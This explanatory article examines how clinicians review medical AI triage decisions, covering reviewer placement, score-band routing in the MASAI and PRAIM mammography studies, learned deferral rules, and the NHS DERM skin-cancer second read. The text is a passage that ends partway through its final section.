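# Human review of medical AI triage: who reviews, what they see, and when they can overturn the machine

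## How a triage decision is made and where a clinician can check it

Medical AI triage software sorts patients by urgency or by whether they need further assessment. Health services use it on photographs of skin lesions and on mammograms and other scans, and researchers have begun trying it on conversations between patients and chatbots. In human review, a clinician (the reviewer) checks the software's decision before or after it takes effect. The reviewer overturns the decision by replacing it with a different one.

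Hospitals turn to this software mostly because they have too few specialists. UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of the urgent ones turn out to be cancer. Breast screening is also short of staff. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%. Software that could safely send home many of the people without cancer would free a lot of specialist time. It would also send home some people with cancer, and the designs in use differ in whether a clinician has a chance to prevent that.

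### From image to decision

DERM, a skin cancer tool made by Skin Analytics, shows the steps. A healthcare assistant or clinical photographer takes a dermoscopic image, a magnified and specially lit photograph of the lesion, using a smartphone with a lens attachment. The software compares the image with a list of possible diagnoses, from melanoma down to benign. Each serious diagnosis has a threshold, a score above which the software flags the case. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) explains that the software labels the lesion with the most serious diagnosis whose threshold the image crosses, even if a harmless diagnosis is more likely. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, give the hypothetical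 case of a mole with a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of being melanoma, which the software might label melanoma. A patient stays on the urgent pathway if any lesion gets a label other than benign, and is otherwise eligible for discharge from it.

AI triage can use data other than images. *Sequential Clinical Decision Making* (2021) discusses a proposal by Kessler and colleagues to use suicide prediction models in a clinical triage system. Thresholds on a patient's risk score would determine who gets a full clinical assessment.

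The threshold sets the balance between missed disease and false alarms. NHSX's *Operating Point* calls it the "operating point" and describes it as something developers can adjust. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives results for the same model at several thresholds. If the model flags everyone with at least a 10% risk, it catches 97% of the people with the disease and clears 70% of those without it. At a 20% threshold, these figures are 93% and 80%, and at 50% the model catches only 76% of the people with the disease.

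How a threshold was chosen also affects how far to trust it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies and found that most used the vendor's default or a value fixed on earlier cases. One study tuned its threshold on the same cases it used for testing, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Even a strict threshold can miss disease in new patients. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) chose rule-out thresholds at which none of the cleared cases in its past data had the disease, then kept them fixed. The software cleared 70.1% of new cases assessed during surgery, and about 1 in 37 of those clearances was wrong.

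### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A patient holding a result wants to know something else: the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the disease, or the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of cleared people who do not. These depend on how common the disease is. Writing p for the proportion of patients who have it:

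PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

NPV = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

If 600 of 10,000 patients on urgent skin referrals have cancer, software with 97% sensitivity and 70% specificity would flag 582 of them and miss 18. Of the 9,400 without cancer, it would flag 2,820 and clear 6,580. In total, it would refer 3,402 people, 17% of whom have cancer, and discharge 6,598, of whom 18 (about 1 in 367) have cancer. Its negative predictive value (NPV) would be 99.7%.

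The model in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* has the same sensitivity and specificity at its 10% threshold, but 41% of its patients had the disease. Its PPV is 69% and its NPV is 97%, so about 1 in 33 of the people it clears has the disease. An NPV of 99.7% is therefore high partly because cancer is rare among the people referred. Even discharging all 10,000 without assessing anyone would give an NPV of 94%.

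The example's figures are towards the favourable end of the evidence. The 97% comes from the company's NHS data, as reported by NICE. The 70% is the bottom of the 70.1–73.4% range that Thomas and colleagues calculated by counting precancerous lesions among those DERM should flag. When only cancers counted, the same version of DERM had a specificity of 61–65%, and the company assumed 42% in its economic model. At 42%, the software would discharge 3,966 people instead of 6,598, with the same 18 cancers among them.

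### Five positions for the reviewer

A service can place its reviewer at one of five points in the triage process, and that choice determines which of the software's mistakes a person could notice.

| The reviewer checks | Cases read, of 10,000 | AI errors within reach | AI errors out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every case | 10,000 | 18 missed cancers, 2,820 false alarms | None |
| Only the AI's discharges | 6,598 | 18 missed cancers | 2,820 false alarms |
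| Only the AI's referrals | 3,402 | 2,820 false alarms | 18 missed cancers |
| Only disagreements or uncertain cases | Depends on the rule | Errors where a human reader differs, or where the score is middling | Errors the human reader shares, or where the score is extreme |
| No case | 0 | None | All |

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). When clinicians review every case, they have a chance to catch every error, but the software doesn't reduce the number of cases they read. It can still change the order of the queue. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models radiology departments where flagged images go to the front. If the software misses a patient's disease, a radiologist still reads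 the images, but later than if they had been flagged. Services can also vary the number of readers. In a Swedish breast screening trial that Sossavi and colleagues include, two radiologists read each mammogram in the highest risk band and one read each of the others.

A clinician can nominally check every triage decision but may still let errors through if they have only thirty seconds per case and no way to reverse the result. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary with four conditions for useful review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene.

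When a clinician reviews only the cases the software discharges, they are looking only for missed disease. The NHS skin cancer pathway has used this arrangement, calling it a "second read". The software's false alarms go to a hospital specialist like any other referral, and ruling them out takes up that specialist's time. The reviewer can also create new false alarms by overturning correct discharges.

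**Clinicians review only the referrals.** The software's clearances take effect unchecked. In the breast screening studies with this design, the software cleared between 20% and 70% of examinations. The "automated" use of DERM that NICE describes also works this way: people with benign results leave the urgent pathway, while an NHS dermatologist reviews every lesion labelled cancer or precancer. Autonomous use, in which some AI decisions take effect without a clinician checking them, can therefore still involve a lot of human reading. The reviewer can cancel false alarms (and may wrongly cancel a true one) but never sees the 18 people who went home.

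**Only disagreements or uncertain cases.** In the disagreement version, a clinician and the software judge each case separately, and another human decision, called arbitration, settles the cases where they differ. A cancer that both miss never reaches arbitration, so the overlap between human and machine errors matters as much as the accuracy of either. Some services review disagreements in one direction only. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers looked again when human readers had cleared a woman but the software had flagged her. That step could add recalls (calling a woman back for further tests) but not cancel them.

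The uncertainty version needs two thresholds. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the software treats scores below the lower threshold as normal and scores above the upper one as suspicious, and a radiologist reads everything in between. The suicide-risk proposal likewise gives scarce clinical assessments to the patients whose scores leave the most doubt. This works to the extent that errors cluster among the middle scores, because the radiologist won't see a cancer with a very low score.

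If clinicians review no cases, errors surface only when a patient develops symptoms or comes back. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed four studies that measured AI working alone, but left those results out of their pooled analysis because the arrangement has no direct counterpart in clinical practice.

### What a reviewer would add to the example

Suppose a reviewer reads all 6,598 discharges, catches 80% of the cancers and overturns 40% of the benign cases. Thomas and colleagues put the overturn rate, the share of reviewed AI decisions that the reviewer reverses, at 40–50% for DERM's discharges, and this example uses the low end. The reviewer would find about 14 of the 18 cancers and send back about 2,630 people without cancer. The whole pathway's sensitivity would rise from 97% to 99.4%, and its specificity would fall from 70% to 42%.

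Adding the second read brings the total to roughly 12,650 specialist assessments, more than if a dermatologist had looked at all 10,000 referrals once. The reviewer reads 6,598 cases, and hospital dermatologists assess the 3,402 people the software referred plus about 2,650 whom the reviewer sent back. A quick second read may take less effort than a full assessment, and the hospital may not have to supply the reader. But at the £17 per case that NICE lists for a review by the company's dermatologist, the reads would cost about £112,000, or some £7,800 per extra cancer, not counting the hospital's cost of seeing the people sent back. Whether that is worth it depends heavily on which cancers they are, because melanoma accounts for about 1% of skin cancers and 90% of skin cancer deaths.

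All of this depends on the 80%, and therefore on who reads the discharges. NICE's external assessors estimated that review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which implies a reviewer who catches three in five of the missed cancers. Rarity itself seems to make readers miss more cancers. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, so that about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. They also knew the second reading was an experiment, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the same pattern in laboratory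 search tasks, where misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets went from half of all images to 1%. Cancers among the discharges are rarer still, at 1 in 367.

A reviewer who overturns 40% of benign discharges is admittedly not behaving like those radiologists, whose false alarms if anything fell when cancer was rare. Sending back 40% of the discharges at random would catch about 7 of the 18 cancers, so the reviewer's skill accounts for the other 7 caught.

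That skill depends on the reviewer having information the software did not. Any cancer among the discharged patients is one the software did not flag, and a dermatologist with only the same photograph may well find it unremarkable too. With the patient's history or a second photograph, the reviewer may make mistakes on different patients than the software does, and so could catch some of the cancers it missed.

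The hardest thing to find out is whether the reviewer was right. A biopsy settles the matter, but doctors cannot ethically biopsy thousands of people whose lesions look harmless. This leads to verification bias, the distortion that arises when only some cases get the test that establishes the truth. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if mainly the flagged cases get that test, sensitivity will look too high and specificity too low. In the example, suppose everyone the hospital sees gets a definite answer and nobody else does. With no reviewer, the 18 missed cancers never enter the data, and the software appears to have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. With the reviewer, the same software appears to have about 98% sensitivity and 48% specificity.

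The same effect appears in real data. Earnshaw and colleagues report a specificity of 21% for DERM, far below the 70% in the example, but they calculated it only from lesions with a biopsy result. This excluded most of the harmless lesions that DERM correctly cleared, because they were never biopsied.

Following patients over time is one way to find missed cases. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months after a mammogram. A pathway in which software replaced one of two human readers found 92% of the cancers that the original screening detected. Its sensitivity was 49% when cancers found later were included, some of which may not have been visible at the time of the mammogram. Statistical correction is of limited help. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that these methods break down when a test misses few cases, as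 a good triage tool does.

A service can also check a random sample of the people it clears. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* describes a diabetic eye screening programme in which a second grader rechecks a random 15% of the images that the first grader marked negative. In the cancer example, a 15% audit would mean reading about 990 discharges, which would contain two or three of the 18 cancers on average. With so few, even a perfect reader would struggle to tell whether the software was missing 18 cancers in 10,000 referrals or twice that number.

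## Rules that decide which cases a human reads

If clinicians read only some of the cases, the service needs a rule for choosing them. The simplest rule uses fixed score bands. The service divides the software's risk scores into ranges in advance and gives each range a set amount of human reading, regardless of who the reader is.

### One radiologist or two

The best evidence on score bands comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the Swedish trial mentioned above. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to ordinary double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the program Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. A radiologist read every examination, and a second radiologist also read those that scored 10.

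In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that radiologists saw the AI score in their worklist and next to the images, so they knew it before they started reading. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks over suspicious areas, but only after a first look without them. Scores above 9.8, roughly the top 1%, had an extra flag, and radiologists had instructions to recall women with these scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could also send a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

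Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Score | Radiologists reading | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 490 examinations with the extra flag contained 136 of the 244 cancers found in this group. Radiologists still often overturned the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women with the extra flag over the whole trial, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Recalling all these women automatically would have caused many false alarms.

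Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. The reduction was less than half because high-risk examinations still had two readers and because the count includes readings at the joint meetings. Assuming a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, Lång and colleagues estimate that the reduction saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time for the first 80,000 women in the trial.

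Hernström and colleagues report 338 cancers in the AI group, despite fewer readings, and 262 in the control group. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cancers of that kind never would.

Finding more cancers at screening helps women only if it prevents something worse later, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those found between a clear screen and the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the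 confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 20% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. The 76 extra cancers alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, roughly two-thirds of the gain. Many of them might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused trouble. Two years of follow-up can't separate the two.

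MASAI also changed several things at once. One radiologist read most scans instead of two, but radiologists also had a risk score and, on some scans, marks. An earlier meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that a second human reader adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. Removing that reader from 92% of scans presumably reduced detection, but the scores and marks presumably more than made up for it. We can't tell from the trial how many cancers would be missed if the routing rule were used without the scores and marks.

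The 29% also does not apply to other ways of using a score. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled MASAI with two other prospective trials and estimated that 13% more cancers were found, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using that figure because the three trials were designed to answer different questions.

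### An alert after the radiologist has cleared the scan

In the German PRAIM study, the software flagged only scans at the two ends of its score range. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as "normal" in the worklist. The most suspicious 1.5% were covered by what the developers call a safety net. If a radiologist cleared one of these scans, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to either change the decision or reject the alert.

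The radiologist therefore formed an opinion before seeing the alert, whereas MASAI's radiologists knew the score from the start. The "normal" tag, however, was visible before anyone opened the scan.

In 260,739 of the examinations, at least one radiologist used the AI software. The alerts worked out as follows:

| Stage | Examinations |
| --- | --- |
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist cleared the scan and saw the alert | 2,233 |
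| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

About one displayed alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a good yield for a second look at scans a radiologist had already cleared. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably a little too strong, since the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same scans. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. The study followed women for as little as 200 days, too short for most interval cancers to appear.

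At the other end of the range, radiologists could overturn a "normal" tag. They sent 8,032 of the 154,891 tagged scans to a consensus meeting and recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. Reading the "normal" scans therefore produced about 94 false alarms for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, the detection rate would have been 16.7% above the control group's instead of 17.6%, and the recall rate 15% lower. The calculation leaves out any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

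The 17.6% figure calls for some caution because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some read the "normal" scans in it and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had a better zoom. As a result, the control group had a disproportionate number of suspicious scans. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. After statistical adjustment for the radiologists' choices, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7. The alert counts are firmer evidence because they don't depend on this adjustment.

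### Learned deferral

MASAI and PRAIM both set their cut-offs from the software's score alone. Neither rule included an estimate of how well a radiologist would do on the case in question. Deferral means passing a case to a human instead of letting the software decide it, and learned deferral bases that choice on past decisions by both. It sends a case to a human when:

expected loss if the AI decides > expected loss if the human decides + cost of the human's reading

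A loss is a number for how bad a mistake is, and the expected loss is that number multiplied by the chance of making the mistake. Suppose a missed cancer counts as 100, an unnecessary recall as 1 and a radiologist's reading time as 0.2. Suppose also that radiologists miss 20% of cancers, and wrongly recall 3% of healthy women with scans like A and 10% of those with scans like B.

| | Scan A | Scan B |
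| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of cancer | 0.1% | 2% |
| AI's better option | Clear | Recall |
| AI's expected loss | 0.001 × 100 = 0.10 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 |
| Radiologist's expected loss | 0.001 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.999 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.02 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.50 |
| With reading time added | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Who decides | AI | Radiologist |

The radiologist is better than the AI on both scans, but on scan A the improvement is too small to be worth the time. A service with too few radiologists can raise the formula's penalty for human reading until its radiologists have enough hours to read the cases deferred to them.

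Now suppose scan B shows a type of tumour that radiologists miss 60% of the time. The radiologist's expected loss, including reading time, rises to 1.50, so the AI should keep the case and recall the woman. A score band can't account for this change in the radiologist's accuracy, because it is based only on the AI's certainty, which is the same as before.

An older method, rejection learning, works much like a score band: the model declines to answer when its confidence is too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) showed in *Predict Responsibly* that this is a special case of "learning to defer", in which the human is equally good at everything. In their example, software is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the software should answer despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if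 a doctor is biased against a group of patients, a fairer model should pass on fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues tested the method on simulated decision-makers because data on real ones was hard to get.

Three years later, Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) examined how to train such a system. Training the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together can work better than the obvious method of adding the rule afterwards, because a model trained first uses some of its limited capacity on cases the human will handle. In their illustration, an expert is perfect on one large group of patients, and the model is too simple to fit everyone. The model fits both groups badly when trained alone, but when trained with the deferral rule it can leave the large group to the expert and get the small one right.

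Their solution treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give, alongside the diagnoses. For each past case, training tries to minimise:

−log p(correct diagnosis) − e × log p(defer)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and e is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the model for the correct diagnosis, and the second rewards it for deferring only on cases the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that solving this training problem optimally gives the best possible deferral rule when all mistakes count equally and deferring carries no penalty. That rule defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. However, their chest X-ray experiments used synthetic experts.

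Deferral rules can also differ a lot in how much human work they create. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to ordinary learning to defer. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, this version deferred 36% of patients, while the ordinary one had to defer 69% to reach the same accuracy.

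Google researchers brought the idea closer to hospital practice with CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues). CoDoC uses an existing diagnostic model's confidence score to choose between the model's answer and the normal clinical process, which in breast screening can be two readers plus arbitration. Google DeepMind (2023) reported 25% fewer false positives on a large set of past UK mammograms and described the settings as "hypothetical".

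The closest recent test against real radiologists concerns liver scarring. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver* describes a decision model, similar to CoDoC, that chooses between a CT model and a radiologist. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the CT model was better at early scarring, which is the kind of difference learned deferral is meant to exploit. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7–92.0% across its test sets. But none of these studies used a learned rule to decide which live patients a clinician saw. The much cruder rules in MASAI and PRAIM have far better clinical evidence behind them.

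A simple rule that sends the AI's uncertain cases to a physician may still get much of the benefit. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested several arrangements on chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read first and passed uncertain cases to a physician, 82.4% when physicians read first and passed uncertain cases to the AI, 84.7% for the AI alone and 80.8% for physicians alone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the differences could partly be due to chance. But when the AI read first, physicians had to read as few as 21% of the cases.

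### Agreement between two models

A service can also run two models on each case and ask for human review only when they disagree. This rule needs no confidence scores or record of past human decisions, but it relies on the two models being unlikely to make the same mistake.

Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using 300 messages that patients had written to an online medical service. Language models sorted each message into one of four levels of urgency. For each of five pairs of models, Zhou and Li took the messages on which both models gave the same answer and compared that answer with the label the two researchers had agreed on.

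| Label the two models agreed on | Share of all messages with this correct label | How often the agreed label was correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-care | 48% | 91–98% |
| Schedule a visit | 31% | 54–63% |
| Urgent review within 24–48 hours | 12% | 24–27% |
| Emergency | 9% | 45–56% |

When two models agreed that a patient could manage at home, they were nearly always right, but they were wrong roughly three times in four when they agreed that a patient needed urgent review.

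Part of the reason is that urgent cases were rare, which lowers the predictive value of an urgent label just as it does for a positive cancer test. The instructions probably mattered too. Zhou and Li told every model to choose the more serious label when in doubt, so the models all tended to overstate urgency. In the published counts, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B agreed on "urgent" 66 times and were right 17 times. Most of the 49 errors overstated urgency. At most 16 could have been true emergencies, because the set contained 26 emergencies and the pair had correctly agreed on 10 of them. At least 33 were therefore patients who needed less urgent care.

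So most of these agreed errors waste a clinician's time and don't endanger the patient. A service could reasonably accept self-care when both models agree on it, audit those cases regularly, and have a clinician check every message that either model calls urgent or an emergency. Zhou and Li suggest something similar. But the finding that agreement on self-care is nearly always right rests on only 47 to 75 messages per pair of models, and no clinician checked the reference labels. The models were also small, and a stronger pair could do better.

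The saving is moderate in any case, because the pairs disagreed on 32–43% of messages and all of those would go to a human. Zhou and Li estimated the benefit of this review by assuming that the human always answers correctly, which is generous because messages on which two models disagree are likely to be ambiguous.

A service can choose cases for human review by predicting where a clinician would disagree with its model, instead of running a second model. *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) applied this to a chest X-ray tool already in use. Radiologists disagreed with the tool on 6.5% of findings on average, and the expected reduction in their workload was only 4.8%. The main obstacle was false predictions of disagreement, which sent radiologists cases where they would have agreed with the tool.

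### Where the rules go wrong

If a service leaves low-scoring cases unread, no human sees the cases of disease that the software scored lowest. Low scores are common among interval cancers, the ones that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial mammography model. The newer version put 93.5% of the cancers found at screening into the top score band, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers in that band was about 45% with both versions.

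Human readers would also have missed some of the low-scoring cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* looked back at 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had scores of 1–7. Radiologists who knew the diagnosis re-examined the earlier scans and saw no sign of cancer in 12 of those 19. The other seven showed something a human could have noticed, but the original readers had not acted on it. Leaving low-scoring scans unread therefore does harm, but less than the count of low-scoring cancers suggests.

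A service can know in advance that AI scores work poorly for some patients. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined mammograms from people with previous breast surgery or markers left in the breast after a biopsy. Screening missed 18 cancers in this group. The software gave eight of them a low score and nine an intermediate one. In 15 of the 18, it either gave a low score or marked the wrong part of the breast. A service could send all such patients' mammograms to a radiologist whatever the score, though a misplaced mark might still mislead the radiologist.

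Another problem with learned deferral is that it requires an estimate of the human's accuracy. In the worked example, the radiologist should read scan B if radiologists miss 20% of such cancers, but not if they miss more than about 34%. That margin is narrow, given how much radiologists' miss rate changed between the two settings in the experiment by Evans and colleagues.

Past data can also make human reviewers look more accurate than they were. Suppose the software flagged a scan, the radiologist cleared it, and the woman's later cancer diagnosis never reached the dataset. The dataset then records the radiologist as correct and the software's flag as a false alarm. This is verification bias again, and it most distorts the records of cases where the radiologist and the software disagreed, which a deferral rule has to learn from. A rule trained on such records will send too many of these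 cases to humans.

Radiologists' performance and the software's scores can also change over time. In MASAI, the AI group's cancer detection rate was 20% higher than the control group's in the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to work with the software and coming to trust it more. Transpara's developers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations in its top band, but only 7.2% of MASAI's scored that high. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's mammography system, which its developers first tested on past NHS scans. When they ran it on new scans at 12 sites, the spread of scores had changed so much that they had to reset the threshold.

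Finally, the rule changes how common cancer is among the examinations a human reads. The first women in MASAI's AI group had one detected cancer per 164 examinations. If radiologists had stopped reading examinations scored 1–7, the rest would have had one per 39. People tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so radiologists might catch a larger share of the cancers in those examinations and raise more false alarms. An accuracy estimate based on the old mix would then understate both the share of cancers they catch and the rate of false alarms.

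The remaining scans would also take longer to read on average. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on any other. Scans tagged "normal" made up 59% of examinations in the AI group but, by these averages, only 46% of the reading time. A service that plans its staffing by the number of scans removed will overestimate the reading time it saves.

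Radiologists may read scans less carefully when software has labelled them "normal". In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 such scans, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where radiologists read without the AI software, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had also classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000. The numbers of cancers are small, and the radiologists' choice of software may account for some of the gap.

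If radiologists stop reading the easy cases, the service can no longer make this kind of comparison, because it can measure their performance only on the cases the rule sends them. To keep its estimates up to date, it would still have to send radiologists a random sample of the cases the rule would otherwise leave to the software.

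## A dermatologist checks the cases the machine would discharge

The NHS skin cancer pathway has used a simpler rule than score bands or learned deferral. A dermatologist first reviews every case that DERM would discharge. Several hospitals have counts of what this second read caught. Two research teams, working with different hospitals, reached opposite conclusions about whether to keep the second read.

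### The patient's route

A GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to the urgent pathway. At the two hospital trusts that Thomas and colleagues studied, in Birmingham and West Suffolk, the patient then went to an imaging clinic. Staff there recorded the patient's medical history and took smartphone photographs: one showing the lesion's location, a close-up and a dermoscopic image.

Clinic staff also decided whether DERM could assess the lesion. It can't assess lesions wider than the 15 mm lens, open ulcers, lesions under a nail or on the palms or soles, or lesions hidden by hair, tattoos or scars. Those cases, along with cases that had technical problems, went straight to a hospital dermatologist. Together they made up 3,575 of the 14,500 referrals, about a quarter.

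For the rest, DERM analysed the dermoscopic image and gave each lesion one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma (which can spread), basal cell carcinoma (which is common and rarely spreads), Bowen's disease (precancerous), actinic keratosis (also precancerous), atypical mole, or benign. It chose the most serious diagnosis whose threshold the image crossed, even if another was more likely. In Birmingham, one version of the software labelled 540 lesions as melanoma, of which 58 were melanomas.

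If DERM labelled every lesion in a case benign, the case went to the second reader, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics. The consultant had 48 hours to review the smartphone images and medical history and either agree with DERM or overturn its decision. Medical device rules did not require this step. Overturned cases joined the flagged and excluded ones in the queue for a hospital dermatologist, who assessed them remotely and chose between discharge, follow-up and a biopsy or surgery.

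In Birmingham, 4,800 people were referred between April and October 2022. DERM assessed 3,603 of them and marked 1,486 for discharge. The second reader agreed with 898 of those discharges and sent the other 588 patients to the hospital, where a dermatologist discharged 232. DERM alone would have discharged 31% of everyone referred, compared with the 19% who were discharged at that stage with the second read.

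### What the second read caught in Birmingham and West Suffolk

Skin Analytics replaced one version of DERM (version A) with another (version B) in April 2022, partway through the study. The new version was supposed to clear more harmless lesions without missing more cancers. Adding up the two trusts' counts gives these totals:

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discharges reviewed | 1,561 | 1,783 |
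| Overturned by the second reader | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Overturned, then discharged by the hospital | 206 | 270 |
| Cancers found among overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

Thomas and colleagues give inconsistent percentages for cancers. In their results section, cancers make up 2.0% of overturned cases in Birmingham and 1.2% in West Suffolk, but their discussion gives 1.2% for version A as a whole. The counts give 2.2% in Birmingham (11 of 502), 1.2% in West Suffolk (1 of 81) and 2.1% overall. Either way, about 98% of the patients the second reader sent to hospital did not have a confirmed cancer.

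Those overturns weren't necessarily all mistakes. Version B labelled 123 lesions benign that dermatologists diagnosed as precancerous or as atypical moles, and the pathway is meant to keep such patients for a hospital dermatologist. Across both versions, the hospitals discharged only 36% of the patients whose cases were overturned. The other 841 stayed for follow-up or a biopsy, or were still waiting for a result when the study ended. The discharge rate differed a lot between trusts. For version A, Birmingham's dermatologists discharged 39% of the patients the second reader had sent them, and West Suffolk's discharged 11%.

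Version A also labelled three rare cancers benign. Two were melanoma deposits beneath the skin that had caused no change on the surface. A panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert later judged that these two cases should never have gone through the service. The third was a lymphoma that was visible on the skin.

Thomas and colleagues put the most weight on the second readers finding no cancers among version B's discharges. If those discharges had contained detectable cancers at version A's rate, the second readers would have found about 14, so chance is a poor explanation for finding none. They conclude that the evidence is sufficient to remove the second read. They also propose that, in general, software should meet its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites before the second read is removed. Version B had been running for about six months at two trusts.

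### Whether the zero is real

The zero covers only cancers that someone had confirmed by the time the study ended. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a published *Commentary*, noticed that far fewer cancers of any kind appeared in the records after the switch to version B:

| Share of all referrals with a recorded skin cancer | Version A period | Version B period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birmingham | 15.9% | 8.0% |
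| West Suffolk | 15.5% | 9.6% |

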